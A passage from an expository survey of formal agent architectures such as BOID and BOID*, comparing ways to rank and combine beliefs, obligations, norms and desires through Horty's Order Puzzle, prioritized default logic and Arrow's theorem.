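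BOID has no type for the two rankings with desires in the middle, because it can only place its whole obligation set above desires or below them. To get these rankings, the designer would have to split the set in two, which Dastani and van der Torre allow.

The word "social" also means different things in the two models. In BOID, a social agent never breaks a promise just because it would rather do something else, but in Dignum and colleagues' model it might, if it ranks obligations last. How often it does so depends on its norms. If they include the book-buying agent's norm of fulfilling all commitments when possible, a norm backs most promises, and where the designer ranks obligations matters much less.

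### Protecting the goals an agent already has

Once a BOID agent has selected a candidate goal set, that set supplies its intentions for the next round. Ranking intentions above obligations and desires protects earlier decisions from new motives. If an agent intends to go to the cinema and then finds that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. Beliefs can still defeat an intention. If the agent intends to drive to its mother-in-law's house but its car breaks down, it drops the plan and everything derived from it.

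The opposite design ranks intentions last, as BODI and BDOI do. Broersen and colleagues call such agents open-minded. These agents give up a plan whenever a new desire or obligation conflicts with it, so one that keeps forming new desires may finish very little.

Because intentions rank first, the outcome can depend on the order in which motives arrive. For example, a BIOD agent is social and ranks obligations above desires. On Monday it wants to see a film on Saturday, and since nothing conflicts with this desire, it becomes an intention. On Tuesday the agent's mother asks for help on Saturday, which creates an obligation to go. The agent sees the film anyway, because the film is now an intention. If she had asked on the Sunday before, the agent would have gone to help her, because the film would have been only a desire when the two conflicted. Broersen and colleagues accept that a social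 agent may violate an obligation because of an earlier intention. People treat earlier plans in much the same way, up to a point. But a designer who chose a social type to make the agent dependable may be surprised that a desire can override an obligation if it has already become an intention.

Dignum and colleagues treat commitment as a matter of degree. In the simplest process, the agent generates all its goals afresh from its current motives and replaces the old ones. They note that this suits only an agent with no commitment to what it is already doing. Usually, the agent works out which new goals it would prefer and compares them with its current ones. If it is strongly committed, the alternative has to be "really much better" before it drops a current goal.

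An ordering alone cannot express "really much better", because it doesn't show how far apart the options are. If the options differ in something measurable, the designer can set a threshold. Suppose the book-buying agent has decided to pay Amazon $40 and then reconsiders El Cheapo. Switching saves $2 if Amazon charges its cancellation fee and $12 if Amazon waives it. With a threshold of $5, the agent switches only if Amazon waives the fee. Otherwise, the designer can list the kinds of motive that reopen a decision. The list might include an emergency but not an invitation to dinner.

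An agent may also need to drop an existing goal even when nothing competes with it. Dignum and colleagues mention a person whose goal is to earn money and who then wins a lottery. The goal is still achievable, but the reason for it has gone. A BOID agent that stores the goal as an unconditional intention would keep pursuing it because no belief contradicts it. The designer therefore has to record why the agent adopted each goal, so that the agent can drop it when that reason disappears.

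An agent can postpone a displaced goal instead of abandoning it. Broersen and colleagues describe an agent that is about to go on vacation when it hears that its mother-in-law is in hospital. It has to visit her, but it can take the vacation afterwards. The basic procedure handles this poorly because "vacation" and "visit" conflict unless the rules include dates. Broersen and colleagues leave the scheduling of postponed intentions to later work.

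### A trivial promise against a strong desire

A fixed hierarchy is easy to program and predict, but it does not account for how much is at stake. Suppose a dutiful agent has promised to return a magazine to a neighbour on Saturday afternoon. Its sister, who lives abroad and whom it has not seen for two years, will be in town only that afternoon, and it very much wants to see her. It cannot do both. The neighbour would hardly notice if the magazine came back on Sunday, but the dutiful agent still returns it on Saturday. A stronger desire to see the sister would not change this, because the agent compares only the sources of the two motives, not their strength.

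Ranking desires first works in this case but gives very bad results in others. A hedonistic agent that has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital for an operation would stay at home if it wanted to nap. Each of the six hierarchies ranks obligations either above or below desires, so each gives the wrong result in one of these two cases unless a norm changes the outcome.

The B-DOING model contains the information the agent needs, because its cost of punishment is presumably tiny for the magazine and large for the missed operation. But a fixed hierarchy uses this cost only to rank obligations against each other. In the simplest design by Dignum and colleagues, the agent always tries the preference from its obligations first, then from its norms, then from its desires. They note that such an agent needs no sophisticated reasoning but does not distinguish between the consequences of different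 situations.

A trivial obligation should not automatically give way when it conflicts with another. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. A norm requires him to tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but neglecting it without telling Bob will make Al look unreliable, which may harm him greatly. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al has decided against the task, so an agent that compares just the two obligations will miss it. BOID therefore builds each candidate goal set in full before the agent selects one.

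A fixed hierarchy partly defeats this purpose. In the magazine case, the best set of goals is probably to see the sister, tell the neighbour, and return the magazine on Sunday. An agent that ranks all obligations above all desires never builds that set, because it applies the obligation first, which blocks the visit. If the designer gives the two rules the same priority, the agent builds both sets and can compare them.

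Dastani and van der Torre suggest a different repair. They note that an agent may rank some of its obligations above some of its desires and other desires above other obligations, and that the designer can then divide the sources into smaller ones. For the magazine and the hospital, this ranking would do:

serious obligations ≻ strong desires ≻ minor obligations ≻ weak desires

The agent now sees its sister and drives the neighbour to hospital. But the hierarchy doesn't determine which obligations are serious, so someone has to decide. The number of possible rankings also rises quickly. If the designer splits desires, obligations and norms into two grades each, and always ranks the upper grade of a source above its lower grade, there are 90 possible rankings instead of six. If the designer keeps splitting until every rule has its own class, they are back to ranking individual rules and have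 lost the convenience of agent types.

### Where the priorities come from

All of these designs treat the priorities as given. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, object to this, and Broersen was one of the original designers of BOID. They adapt a case from the philosopher John Horty, in which an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In BOID, the two obligations would be:

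- promise → meet the friend
- drowning child → help the child

Both rules come from the same source, so the agent type does not determine which takes priority. The designer has to give the second rule a higher number for the agent to do the right thing. But the rules' conditions, that the agent made a promise and that a child is drowning, do not explain why the second rule's number should be higher.

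Pandžić and colleagues' example is a bigger problem for a stable BOID agent than they suggest. The agent is already on its way to lunch, so having lunch is an intention. A BIOD agent ranks intentions above every kind of obligation, so it will walk past the child unless something makes it reconsider.

The revised architecture, BOID*, adds rules that run from a purpose to the means. These rules can use a reversed arrow, so that "help the child ← save life" means "in order to save a life, help the child". The agent can link such rules into a chain. For example, to have dinner it needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket, so it forms the intention to go there. Each chain starts with a purpose that the agent accepts without further reason.

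In the drowning-child case, the agent reasons as follows.

1. It observes that it has made a promise and that a child is drowning. At this stage it uses only its beliefs and existing intentions, and they give it the goal of meeting its friend.
2. It then reasons back from its purposes. In order not to break promises, it should meet the friend. In order to save life, it should help the child.
3. It ranks saving life above not breaking promises, so the second chain prevails.
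4. It adopts a new intention, to help if a child is drowning, and reduces the priority of the lunch intention to 0.

When the agent next generates its goals, the new intention should go first and block lunch. This requires the highest priority number to go first, but the paper's formal definition of goal generation selects the lowest, so a program that followed it exactly would choose lunch. The agent keeps the old intention at a low priority, so it will still meet the people it has promised to meet on days when nobody is drowning. It deletes an intention only if it firmly believes that some necessary condition cannot be met.

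Working back from purposes also removes a kind of wishful thinking that occurs even when beliefs have the highest priority. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if the café stocks it. In the original format, these become a desire, ⊤ → have decaf, and a belief, have decaf → decaf is available. The belief cannot apply until the desire has, so the agent concludes that decaf is available because it wants some. In BOID*, the belief becomes a condition on the goal. The agent forms the intention to have decaf if decaf is available, and does not act on it until it has some evidence of availability. If the agent believes that decaf is unavailable, it forms the intention not to have any.

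BOID* does make the agent's choice easier to explain. The agent can report that it missed lunch to save a life, which is more informative than reporting that rule 2 had a higher number than rule 1. A ranking of purposes should also be easier to apply to new cases than a ranking of rules. If the agent later has to choose between lending a friend its car, as promised, and driving an injured stranger to hospital, the designer only has to record which purpose each act serves.

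The ranking of the purposes is still unexplained, however. In the formal version of the example, the designer adds a line to the agent type that ranks saving life over keeping promises. Pandžić and colleagues hope to replace priorities with rules about priorities, such as one that makes obligations more important than desires in some situations, but they leave this to future work. So BOID* reduces the number of priorities that the designer has to supply without reasons, but not to zero.

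The magazine example remains largely unresolved. The agent type that Pandžić and colleagues assume still ranks desires below obligations, so the promise to return the neighbour's magazine defeats the wish to see the sister. Returning a magazine and driving somebody to an operation both serve the purpose of keeping promises, and the agent can tell them apart only because the drive also serves the purpose of protecting someone's health.

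Ranking purposes can also demand too much of an agent. Horty's case adapts one that Peter Singer used in 1972 to argue that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief, because the life of a distant stranger matters as much as that of a child in a nearby pond. If the BOID* agent also has the rule "donate the lunch money ← save life", it has a reason to cancel lunch every day.

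## Applying priorities when one motive triggers another

A ranking that gives every rule its own number has no ties, gaps or cycles, and it settles every conflict if all the rules apply from the start. But acting on one motive can make another apply. In the conference example, the agent's duty to take a cheap room depended on its intention to go to Washington. When a low-ranked rule triggers a high-ranked one, the ranking alone does not determine whether the agent should follow the low-ranked rule in the first place. Three established procedures can produce three different sets of goals from the same ranking.

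### The Order Puzzle

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares the three procedures on John Horty's Order Puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders from three officers. The Captain dislikes the cold, the Major wants to save energy, and the Colonel dislikes being too warm and does not care about energy.

| Rank | Officer | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Colonel | heat on → window open |
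| 2 | Major | winter → window shut |
| 1 | Captain | winter → heat on |

The numbers follow military rank. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists priority by rank, or *lex superior*, among the three principles that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use. The other two give priority to the more specific norm and to the more recent one.

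It is winter, and O'Reilly can obey any two of the orders but not all three. If he turns the heat on and keeps the window shut, he breaks only the Colonel's order. If he turns the heat on and opens the window, he breaks only the Major's. If he leaves the heat off and the window shut, he breaks only the Captain's.

Work on such puzzles often uses default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule has a prerequisite, a conclusion and one or more justifications, each of which must be consistent with what the agent accepts. BOID's rules are simple defaults whose only justification is the conclusion. Prioritized default logic adds an ordering of the rules, which controls how the agent generates extensions, or candidate goal sets. Gerhard Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) lets the rules themselves express priorities, so that the agent can reason about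 which rule should prevail. Horty's *Defaults with priorities* (2007) examines how best to use a given ordering.

### Greedy

Under the Greedy procedure, the agent repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion does not contradict anything the agent has accepted. When checking conditions, the agent treats its adopted goals as already achieved.

1. It is winter, so the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Colonel's does not, because nothing has turned the heat on yet. The Major outranks the Captain, so O'Reilly adopts the goal of keeping the window shut.
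2. The Captain's order still applies, so he adopts the goal of turning the heat on.
3. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but opening the window would contradict the goal from step 1. O'Reilly stops.

He ends up with the heat on and the window shut. The Colonel's order has the highest rank, but O'Reilly has already committed himself to the Major's by the time it applies. (Read literally, the formal definition in the paper would let the Colonel's order through at step 3 and produce a contradiction, so a programmer should follow the worked example.)

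BOID's loop is essentially Greedy. In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen (2007) calls a nearly identical procedure the "reconsidering" approach and shows that it fails on puzzles of this kind. The agent that set off for Washington expecting a cheap room near the conference failed in the same way, because its top-ranked belief about hotels applied too late.

Greedy's answer may not last, either. Once the heat is on, the Colonel's order applies from the start, so if O'Reilly works through his orders again, he opens the window. A BIOD agent would keep it shut and go on disobeying the Colonel, because by then the shut window is an intention, and intentions outrank obligations.

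### Reduction

Under Reduction, the agent guesses the final set of goals and then checks the guess.

1. It finds every rule whose condition holds in the present situation or in the guess.
2. It removes the conditions from these rules and keeps their conclusions and ranks.
3. It runs Greedy on the result.
4. It accepts the guess if Greedy produces exactly the same set.

Suppose O'Reilly guesses "heat on, window open". All three conditions hold, which leaves "window open" with rank 3, "window shut" with rank 2 and "heat on" with rank 1. Greedy adds "window open", skips "window shut" and adds "heat on". The result matches the guess, so he accepts it.

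No other guess passes. A guess can have the heat on, off or unspecified, and the window open, shut or unspecified, so there are nine guesses. The three with the heat on all lead to "heat on, window open", which only one of them matches. For the other six, the Colonel's order drops out and Greedy produces "heat on, window shut". All six fail because that result has the heat on and they do not.

Unlike Greedy, Reduction uses a guess that already includes the heat. The Colonel's order therefore applies from the start and overrides the Major's because the Colonel ranks higher.

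### Optimization

Under Optimization, the agent chooses which rules to follow before applying any. It goes down the ranking and keeps each rule unless adding it to those already kept would lead to a contradiction in the present situation.

1. O'Reilly keeps the Colonel's order. With the heat off, it requires nothing.
2. He keeps the Major's order, which leads to a shut window.
3. He rejects the Captain's order. It would turn the heat on, the Colonel's order would then open the window, and the Major's order requires the window to be shut.

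Applying the two remaining orders produces a single goal, to keep the window shut. O'Reilly leaves the heat off because he no longer has a reason to turn it on, and he complies with the Colonel's order by never triggering it. The earlier method of Dastani and van der Torre, which compares the rules that each decision fails, would also favour this outcome, because it fails only the lowest-ranked rule.

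If somebody else has already turned the heat on, O'Reilly should open the window under all three procedures. Their results differ only when it is up to him whether to turn the heat on.

### A promise that depends on a desire

The same structure can arise among an agent's own motives. Suppose a lecturer would like to borrow her neighbour's car on Sunday. They have agreed that if she takes it, she will drive him to the airport at noon. But her family expects everyone home for lunch at noon. She is dutiful, so she ranks obligations above norms and norms above desires.

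| Rank | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Obligation | borrow the car → at the airport at noon |
| 2 | Norm | Sunday → at home at noon |
| 1 | Desire | Sunday → borrow the car |

She cannot be in both places at noon, so "at the airport" and "at home" contradict each other just as "window open" and "window shut" do.

| Procedure | O'Reilly's goals | The lecturer's goals | Motive she fails |
|---|---|---|---|
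| Greedy | Heat on, window shut | Borrow the car, be at lunch | Obligation |
| Reduction | Heat on, window open | Borrow the car, drive to the airport | Norm |
| Optimization | Window shut | Be at lunch | Desire |

With Greedy, she takes the car, goes to lunch and leaves her neighbour without a ride. Her goals are consistent with each other, so a consistency check would not show that a supposedly dutiful agent is about to break a promise. With Reduction, she keeps the promise but misses lunch. She would have gone to lunch if she had not wanted the car, so her lowest-ranked motive in effect overrides a higher one. With Optimization, she goes to lunch and leaves the car with its owner, which is probably what most people would advise.

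### Weakest links and last links

Liao and colleagues also explain the results by treating each chain of rules that starts from the facts as an argument for its final conclusion. Two arguments conflict in the Order Puzzle:

- winter → heat on → window open, with ranks 1 and 3
- winter → window shut, with rank 2

To decide whether to open or shut the window, the agent has to work out the strength of each argument from the ranks of its rules. Nothing opposes the shorter argument for turning the heat on, so the heat is on either way. If an argument is only as strong as its *weakest link*, the argument for opening the window has strength 1 and loses to the argument for shutting it, which gives the same result as Greedy. If the *last link* determines its strength, the argument for opening has strength 3 and wins, which gives the same result as Reduction.

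Liao and colleagues prove that this holds for every complete ranking without ties. They look for *stable* sets of arguments, in which no member defeats another and every argument outside the set is defeated by at least one member. When arguments are compared by their weakest links, there is exactly one stable set, and its conclusions are the same as Greedy's. When they are compared by their last links, the stable sets correspond exactly to the guesses that Reduction accepts.

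The lecturer's promise to her neighbour counts for no more than the desire that triggered it if we judge by weakest links, but it has its full weight if we judge by last links, whatever led to it.

The weakest-link comparison has to ignore rules that two arguments share. Suppose a committee member wants to chair a meeting (rank 1). One rule requires the chair to vote (rank 2), and another requires the chair to abstain (rank 3). Both arguments depend on her desire to be chair, so if she counted it, each would have strength 1. If she ignores it, abstaining has strength 3 and voting has strength 2, so abstaining wins, as it does under Greedy.

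Neither comparison produces Optimization's answer, because both keep the argument for turning on the heat. Liao and colleagues therefore add defeats to the weakest-link version, so that when a chain loses, the agent also rejects the part of it that ends at its weakest rule. In the Order Puzzle, that part is winter → heat on.

When ranks tie, Greedy and the weakest-link comparison can give different results. Suppose someone wants a dog and a cat, both with rank 1, and has two rules of rank 2, not to get a cat if she gets a dog and not to get a dog if she gets a cat. Greedy produces two candidate goal sets, each with the goal of getting one animal and not the other. The weakest-link comparison adds a third, in which she gets both animals and breaks both higher-ranked rules.

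### The dispute over the right answer

Horty defends Reduction's answer. In the passage that Hansen quotes, O'Reilly faces a court-martial for any order he disobeys, unless obeying it would have involved disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns on the heat and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and he can plead that keeping the window shut would have meant disobeying the Colonel. He has no such excuse for Greedy's answer, where he disobeys the Colonel to satisfy the Major.

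Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter, who devised the procedure behind Reduction, reach the same answer from a more general view of default rules. Liao and colleagues report that, for Brewka and Eiter, applying a default means jumping to a conclusion, which the agent then assumes everywhere, including when deciding which other rules apply. The agent must also apply rules in an order compatible with the priorities. Without priorities, the puzzle has two solutions in their system, and the heat is on in both because no rule opposes it. The agent needs the priorities only to decide about the window, where the Colonel outranks the Major.

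Hansen accepts Horty's principle but thinks O'Reilly should apply it to his excuses before he obeys the Captain, not after. The Major's and Colonel's orders conflict only once O'Reilly has obeyed the Captain by turning on the heat. Obeying the Captain therefore forces him to disobey a higher officer, so by Horty's own principle he may ignore the Captain's order.

Hansen also objects that Reduction gives low-ranked orders too much influence. If only the Major and the Colonel had given orders, O'Reilly would keep the window shut. When the Captain, who ranks below both, adds an order about the heating, O'Reilly has to open the window and disobey the Major. Hansen finds it hard to explain why the lowest-ranked officer's order should have this effect.

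In another of Hansen's examples, a person must fight back if attacked, has pacifist ideals that forbid fighting, and is asked to provoke a man who will then attack. Self-defence ranks highest and the request lowest. According to Reduction, the person should provoke the man and fight him. Self-defence outranks the ideals, but Hansen thinks anyone who did this would rightly feel guilty because they could have avoided provoking the man.

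The same puzzle arises with beliefs. You remember from physics that lightning does not strike people in cars, a coroner reports that lightning struck a man, and a neighbour guesses that he was driving. You trust physics most and the neighbour least. Under Greedy, you would believe that lightning struck him in his car, which contradicts the physics. Under Reduction, you would reject the coroner's report because of the neighbour's guess. Only Optimization rejects the guess, which seems clearly right here.

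Hansen's case is weaker when the lowest-ranked rule matters. His examples involve a drink, a provocation and a colleague's prank, and refusing any of these does little harm. Suppose instead that a hospital ranks a nurse's instructions by who issued them. The director requires nurses to stay for an hour with any patient who has received a certain drug. The head of department requires everybody to attend the three o'clock meeting. A junior doctor has prescribed the drug for a patient who needs it now. Under Optimization, the nurse would withhold the drug to avoid a clash with the meeting. Greedy would be even worse, because the nurse would give the drug and then leave the patient alone. Under Reduction, the nurse would sensibly give the drug, stay with the patient and miss the meeting.

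### When a strict ranking gives two answers or none

Even after the designer has chosen Reduction, a complete ranking may not determine the agent's goals. Liao and colleagues give an example with four rules, which could describe an invitation to a party:

| Rank | Rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | bring a cake → go to the party |
| 3 | go to the party → bring a cake |
| 2 | invited → stay at home |
| 1 | invited → go to the party |

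If the agent guesses that it will go to the party and bring a cake, the top rule gives "go to the party" a rank of 4, and the guess passes. If it guesses that it will stay at home, the top two rules do not apply, staying at home (rank 2) outranks going (rank 1), and this guess also passes. In the first guess, going to the party and bringing a cake justify each other, although the only independent reason for going has the lowest rank. Under both Greedy and Optimization, the agent stays at home.

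In other cases Reduction gives no answer. Hansen describes someone whose doctor says to wear a scarf when going out. Her friends, who rank lower, want her to go out without a scarf, and her aunt, who ranks lowest, wants a letter from her. If the guess includes the friends' request, it triggers the doctor's order, which overrides the request. If the guess leaves the request out, nothing triggers the doctor's order, so nothing overrides the request and it has to be included. Since no guess passes, she has no obligation to write to her aunt either, although the letter has nothing to do with the scarf. Optimization drops the friends' request and keeps the letter.

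Optimization produces exactly one result when the ranking is complete, but that result may be empty. The committee member keeps both rules about chairs, since neither applies until she takes the chair. She then rejects her desire to be chair because it would trigger both rules at once, which leaves her with no goals. Under Greedy or Reduction, she would chair the meeting and abstain.

### Choosing a procedure

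Liao and colleagues advise designers to consider both the application and how much computation an answer requires, and do not claim that any of the three is the right logic. They warn that computing Reduction or Optimization through stable sets of arguments is slow for large sets of rules, while Greedy is efficient. For rules as simple as the ones above, however, a program can run Optimization directly, with one consistency check per rule. Reduction is harder to run directly because the program has to test guesses, and ten yes-or-no matters allow 59,049 possible guesses.

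The designer may not have to choose among the three procedures. They all give the same result if no rule's conclusion is the condition of a higher-ranked rule, because the agent then settles every condition before it reaches the rule that depends on it. A program can search for exceptions before the agent runs, and the designer can then examine each one.

Greedy is a poor choice when the high-ranked rule is a belief about what an action will cause, because ignoring the belief does not prevent the effect. It is also risky for obligations the agent brings on itself, such as the lecturer's promise. Optimization handles both cases well if the agent can acceptably give up the lowest-ranked motive. Reduction suits cases where the agent will perform the triggering act anyway. But if the act is certain, the designer can enter it as a fact, and the procedures give the same result, as they did when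 somebody else had turned on the heat.

Optimization also lets an agent escape a high-ranking demand by not triggering it. Hansen sees nothing wrong with this. Someone who has agreed that she will visit a friend if she goes to Luxembourg next month can stay home without breaking her word, and a person can obey every law by living alone on an island. He thinks individuals, not logic, decide whether to avoid a rule's condition or to bring it about and then comply.

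This seems right for promises such as the one about the car, since the neighbour loses nothing he was owed if she never borrows it. But permission to avoid a condition should not turn into a duty to prevent it. Hansen gives the example of a rule that drivers must show their licence if the police stop them. A program that stores this rule as "either the police do not stop you or you show your licence" will derive a duty for a driver without a licence to avoid being stopped. The agent should therefore keep the condition separate from the demand, as all three procedures do.

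In other cases the agent should not avoid the condition. The hospital's director wants nurses to watch patients who have had the drug, not to withhold the drug so that nobody needs watching. The designer can prevent nurses from withholding it by ranking the prescription above the meeting, even though a junior doctor issued the prescription. Under all three procedures, the nurse then gives the drug and stays with the patient.

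## Combining three orderings when no source always wins

Under a fixed hierarchy, the top source alone decides which supplier the book-buying agent pays. A designer who wants all three sources to count needs a method that combines three orderings into one. Voting theorists have worked on the same problem since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of sources, and their best-known result is that every method has a serious drawback.

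### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this result around 1950, while he was still a graduate student. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the version that is now standard. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, each with a complete and transitive ranking of the options, in which ties are allowed. No method of combining the rankings meets all five of these conditions:

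- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

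One step of the proof shows where the trouble comes from. Replace the people with an agent's three sources, and suppose that desires and obligations prevail whenever they agree. Now take these rankings of three options:

| Source | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | A | B | C |
| Obligations | B | C | A |
| Norms | C | A | B |

Desires and obligations both rank B above C, so the result does too. If the result also ranks A above C, desires have overridden the other two sources, which both rank C above A. If it does not, it ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it ranks B above A, and obligations have overridden the other two, which both rank A above B. Either way, one source has overridden the other two on some pair of options. By independence, it will do so whenever the three sources rank that pair as they do here.

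If desires alone can put A above C, they can also decide other pairs. Suppose desires rank the options A, C, B, and the other two sources rank them C, B, A. The result puts A above C because desires do, and C above B because all three sources agree. It must therefore put A above B, although two sources rank B above A. Similar steps give desires control over every pair.

### Why the theorem applies inside one agent

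In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) argue that Arrow's conditions matter even within a single reasoner. It is not obvious why a designer should care about them there, since ignoring a source, unlike ignoring a voter, is unfair to nobody. Doyle and Wellman consider a program with several criteria for deciding what to believe. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the program must decide what to conclude about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Each criterion orders the possible states of belief, and the program needs one overall ordering.

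Their reasons for the conditions mostly come from engineering. Designers cannot foresee every conflict and will add new criteria later, so the method has to accept whatever orderings it receives. No criterion should always prevail, because each covers only part of what matters. Independence ensures that the best option is still the best when other options are removed. A reasoner that refuses to settle conflicts may do worse than one that settles them badly. Doyle and Wellman describe a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. The hay is near and the apples are far away, so the donkey starves if it won't choose between its two criteria.

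Even default rules of the simplest kind can produce all six strict rankings of three options, as Doyle and Wellman show by constructing six such rules. Arrow's theorem therefore applies in full to any general method for combining such rules.

They also extend the theorem to orderings with gaps. In place of completeness, they require *conflict resolution*: if any source ranks two options, the combined ordering must rank them too, if only as tied. Their Pareto condition is also stronger than Arrow's. It puts x above y if at least one source strictly prefers x and none strictly prefers y. When the inputs have gaps, this condition is very demanding. Suppose desires rank only El Cheapo above Amazon, obligations only Amazon above eBay, and norms only eBay above El Cheapo. Nothing opposes any of these preferences, so the combined ordering has to contain all three, and they form a cycle. Not even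 a fixed hierarchy can meet Doyle and Wellman's conditions here. (Their printed definition of a dictator also needs a correction. It requires the dictator's ties to stand, so a hierarchy in which lower sources break ties would have no dictator and would refute the theorem. Arrow's definition, which covers only strict preferences, avoids this.)

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for combining criteria would not need to handle every possible ranking. This seems right for a norm against lying, which always ranks an honest answer above a dishonest one. It is less convincing for desires, which change from day to day, and for penalties, which can also change, for example when Amazon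 waives a fee.

Nguyen (2019) finds that Arrow's other conditions can hold together when one ranking is fixed. But for the result to depend on more than one source across any three options, the fixed ranking must decide the order of at least one pair of them. A designer who treats the norms as fixed can therefore avoid a dictator, but only by letting the norms always decide some of the comparisons.

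Dignum and colleagues rely on Arrow and on Doyle and Wellman, but they state the conditions more loosely. They omit the requirements that there be at least three options and that the method accept any rankings. Their independence condition requires only that nothing except the separate orderings influences the result. Taken literally, all their conditions can be met if the rankings are complete, for example by the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each ranking. The Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition, which requires the combined ranking of any two options to depend only on how each ordering ranks those two. A designer who has read only the looser list could easily miss that dropping Arrow's condition is one way to avoid the impossibility result.

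Each of the usual methods gives up something different:

| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hierarchy | The highest source that distinguishes two options decides between them | Non-dictatorship |
| Pairwise majority | x ranks above y if more sources prefer x | The guarantee of a transitive result |
| Borda count | Options earn points for their positions | Independence |
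| Unanimity | x ranks above y only if no source objects | Completeness |
| Two out of three | The agent adopts an option that at least two sources rank first | An answer in every case |
| Weighted scores | The agent adds up numerical scores from each source | The restriction to rankings |

Letting each source determine the ranking on its own subject, such as obligations for debts and desires for leisure, can conflict with the Pareto condition alone. Doyle and Wellman point out that this follows from a theorem of Amartya Sen's. Suppose obligations determine the order of P and Q and rank P higher, while desires determine the order of R and S and rank R higher. If every source ranks Q above R and S above P, the combined ordering contains a cycle, with P above Q, Q above R, R above S, and S above P.

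### What two of the three sources prefer

Dignum and colleagues suggest two rules to allow more flexibility than a fixed hierarchy, though they admit both are oversimplified. Under Rule 1, the agent follows its desires if no norm or obligation applies, or if those that apply favour the same option. Under Rule 2, it adopts an option that at least two of the three sources prefer. They intend Rule 2 mainly for choices between two options and defend it separately for each pair of sources.

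**Desires and obligations against norms.** The agent chose to take on the obligation, so it apparently considers it more important than the norm. This defence assumes that the agent foresaw the conflict. It also gives an agent an easy way to evade any norm. A lecturer who wants to please a friend could promise to show him the exam questions, and under Rule 2 she should then keep the promise.

When an agent's desires and its society's norms both conflict with an obligation, breaking the obligation mainly affects the one party it is owed to. This is reasonable when the agent cancels a book order, but much less so if the other party has relied on the promise and stands to lose a great deal.

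**Obligations and norms against desires.** Dignum and colleagues rank obligations and norms above desires because other agents would punish the agent for breaking them, which could make it harder for the agent to achieve its own goals later. They make an exception for an agent that does not depend on others. Their argument is based on self-interest, so it gives the agent no reason to keep a promise it can break unnoticed.

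Rule 2 has stronger general support when there are only two options, because Arrow's theorem does not apply. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only method with four properties: it always gives a result, which may be a tie; it treats all voters alike; it treats both options alike; and if an option is tied or ahead, a single voter's shift towards it makes it the winner.

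Fairness is a reason to give voters equal weight, but not a reason to give sources equal weight. In the magazine example, if there is also a norm of keeping commitments, the promise beats the visit to the sister by two to one, however little the neighbour cares about the magazine. Such a norm will favour the same option as obligations in most conflicts, so desires will rarely win.

The outcome also depends on how the designer divides motives into sources. BOID stores obligations and norms together, so the same conflict would be a one-to-one tie there, and Rule 2 would not resolve it. Rule 2 would also not resolve the lecturer's conflict when she wants to go home early, her department's norm requires her to stay, and no obligation applies.

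### Majority rule and the three debts

In the book example, each source puts a different supplier first, so Rule 2 gives no answer. The agent could fall back on a fixed hierarchy, but it needs the sources' full rankings to take all three into account.

| Source | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | El Cheapo ($38) | Amazon ($40) | eBay ($45) |
| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
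| Norms | eBay | Amazon | El Cheapo |

Dignum and colleagues specify only the top-ranked option in each row. The rest of the desires row follows from total cost, including Amazon's fee. The rest of the obligations row follows if a public loss of reputation is worse than some hassle with El Cheapo. The order of Amazon and El Cheapo in the norms row is an assumption for illustration, though it could be defended because Amazon's claim to a fee is legal.

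In his 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow describes majority comparison as a natural way to build a collective ranking. It works well here:

- Amazon beats eBay by two to one, because desires and obligations rank it higher.
- Amazon beats El Cheapo by two to one, because obligations and norms rank it higher.
- eBay beats El Cheapo by two to one, also on obligations and norms.

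The combined ordering is Amazon, eBay, El Cheapo. Only one source ranks Amazon first, but Amazon wins its comparisons with both eBay and El Cheapo because no source ranks it last.

The economist Duncan Black found that majority rule always gives a transitive result when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter likes them less and less on either side of a favourite. The winner is then the favourite of the middle voter. In the book example, the line runs from the lowest total cost to the highest: El Cheapo, Amazon, eBay. Desires peak at one end, norms at the other, and obligations at Amazon, in the middle. Doyle and Wellman doubt that criteria inside a reasoner will usually fit along one line, and there is no reason to expect desires, obligations and norms to do so.

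The result depends on the assumed part of the norms row. If El Cheapo is second and Amazon third in that row, El Cheapo beats Amazon two to one, and the three majorities form a cycle.

The Borda count also ranks Amazon first. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, Amazon gets 4, eBay 3 and El Cheapo 2. If Amazon and El Cheapo swap places in the norms row, all three suppliers get 3 points. Amazon then loses its lead over eBay, although every source still ranks those two as before. Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of change.

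### Weighted scores

If each source gives numerical scores instead of a ranking, the agent can multiply them by weights and add them up, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a minor obligation. Suppose the scores run from 0 for the worst supplier to 10 for the best:

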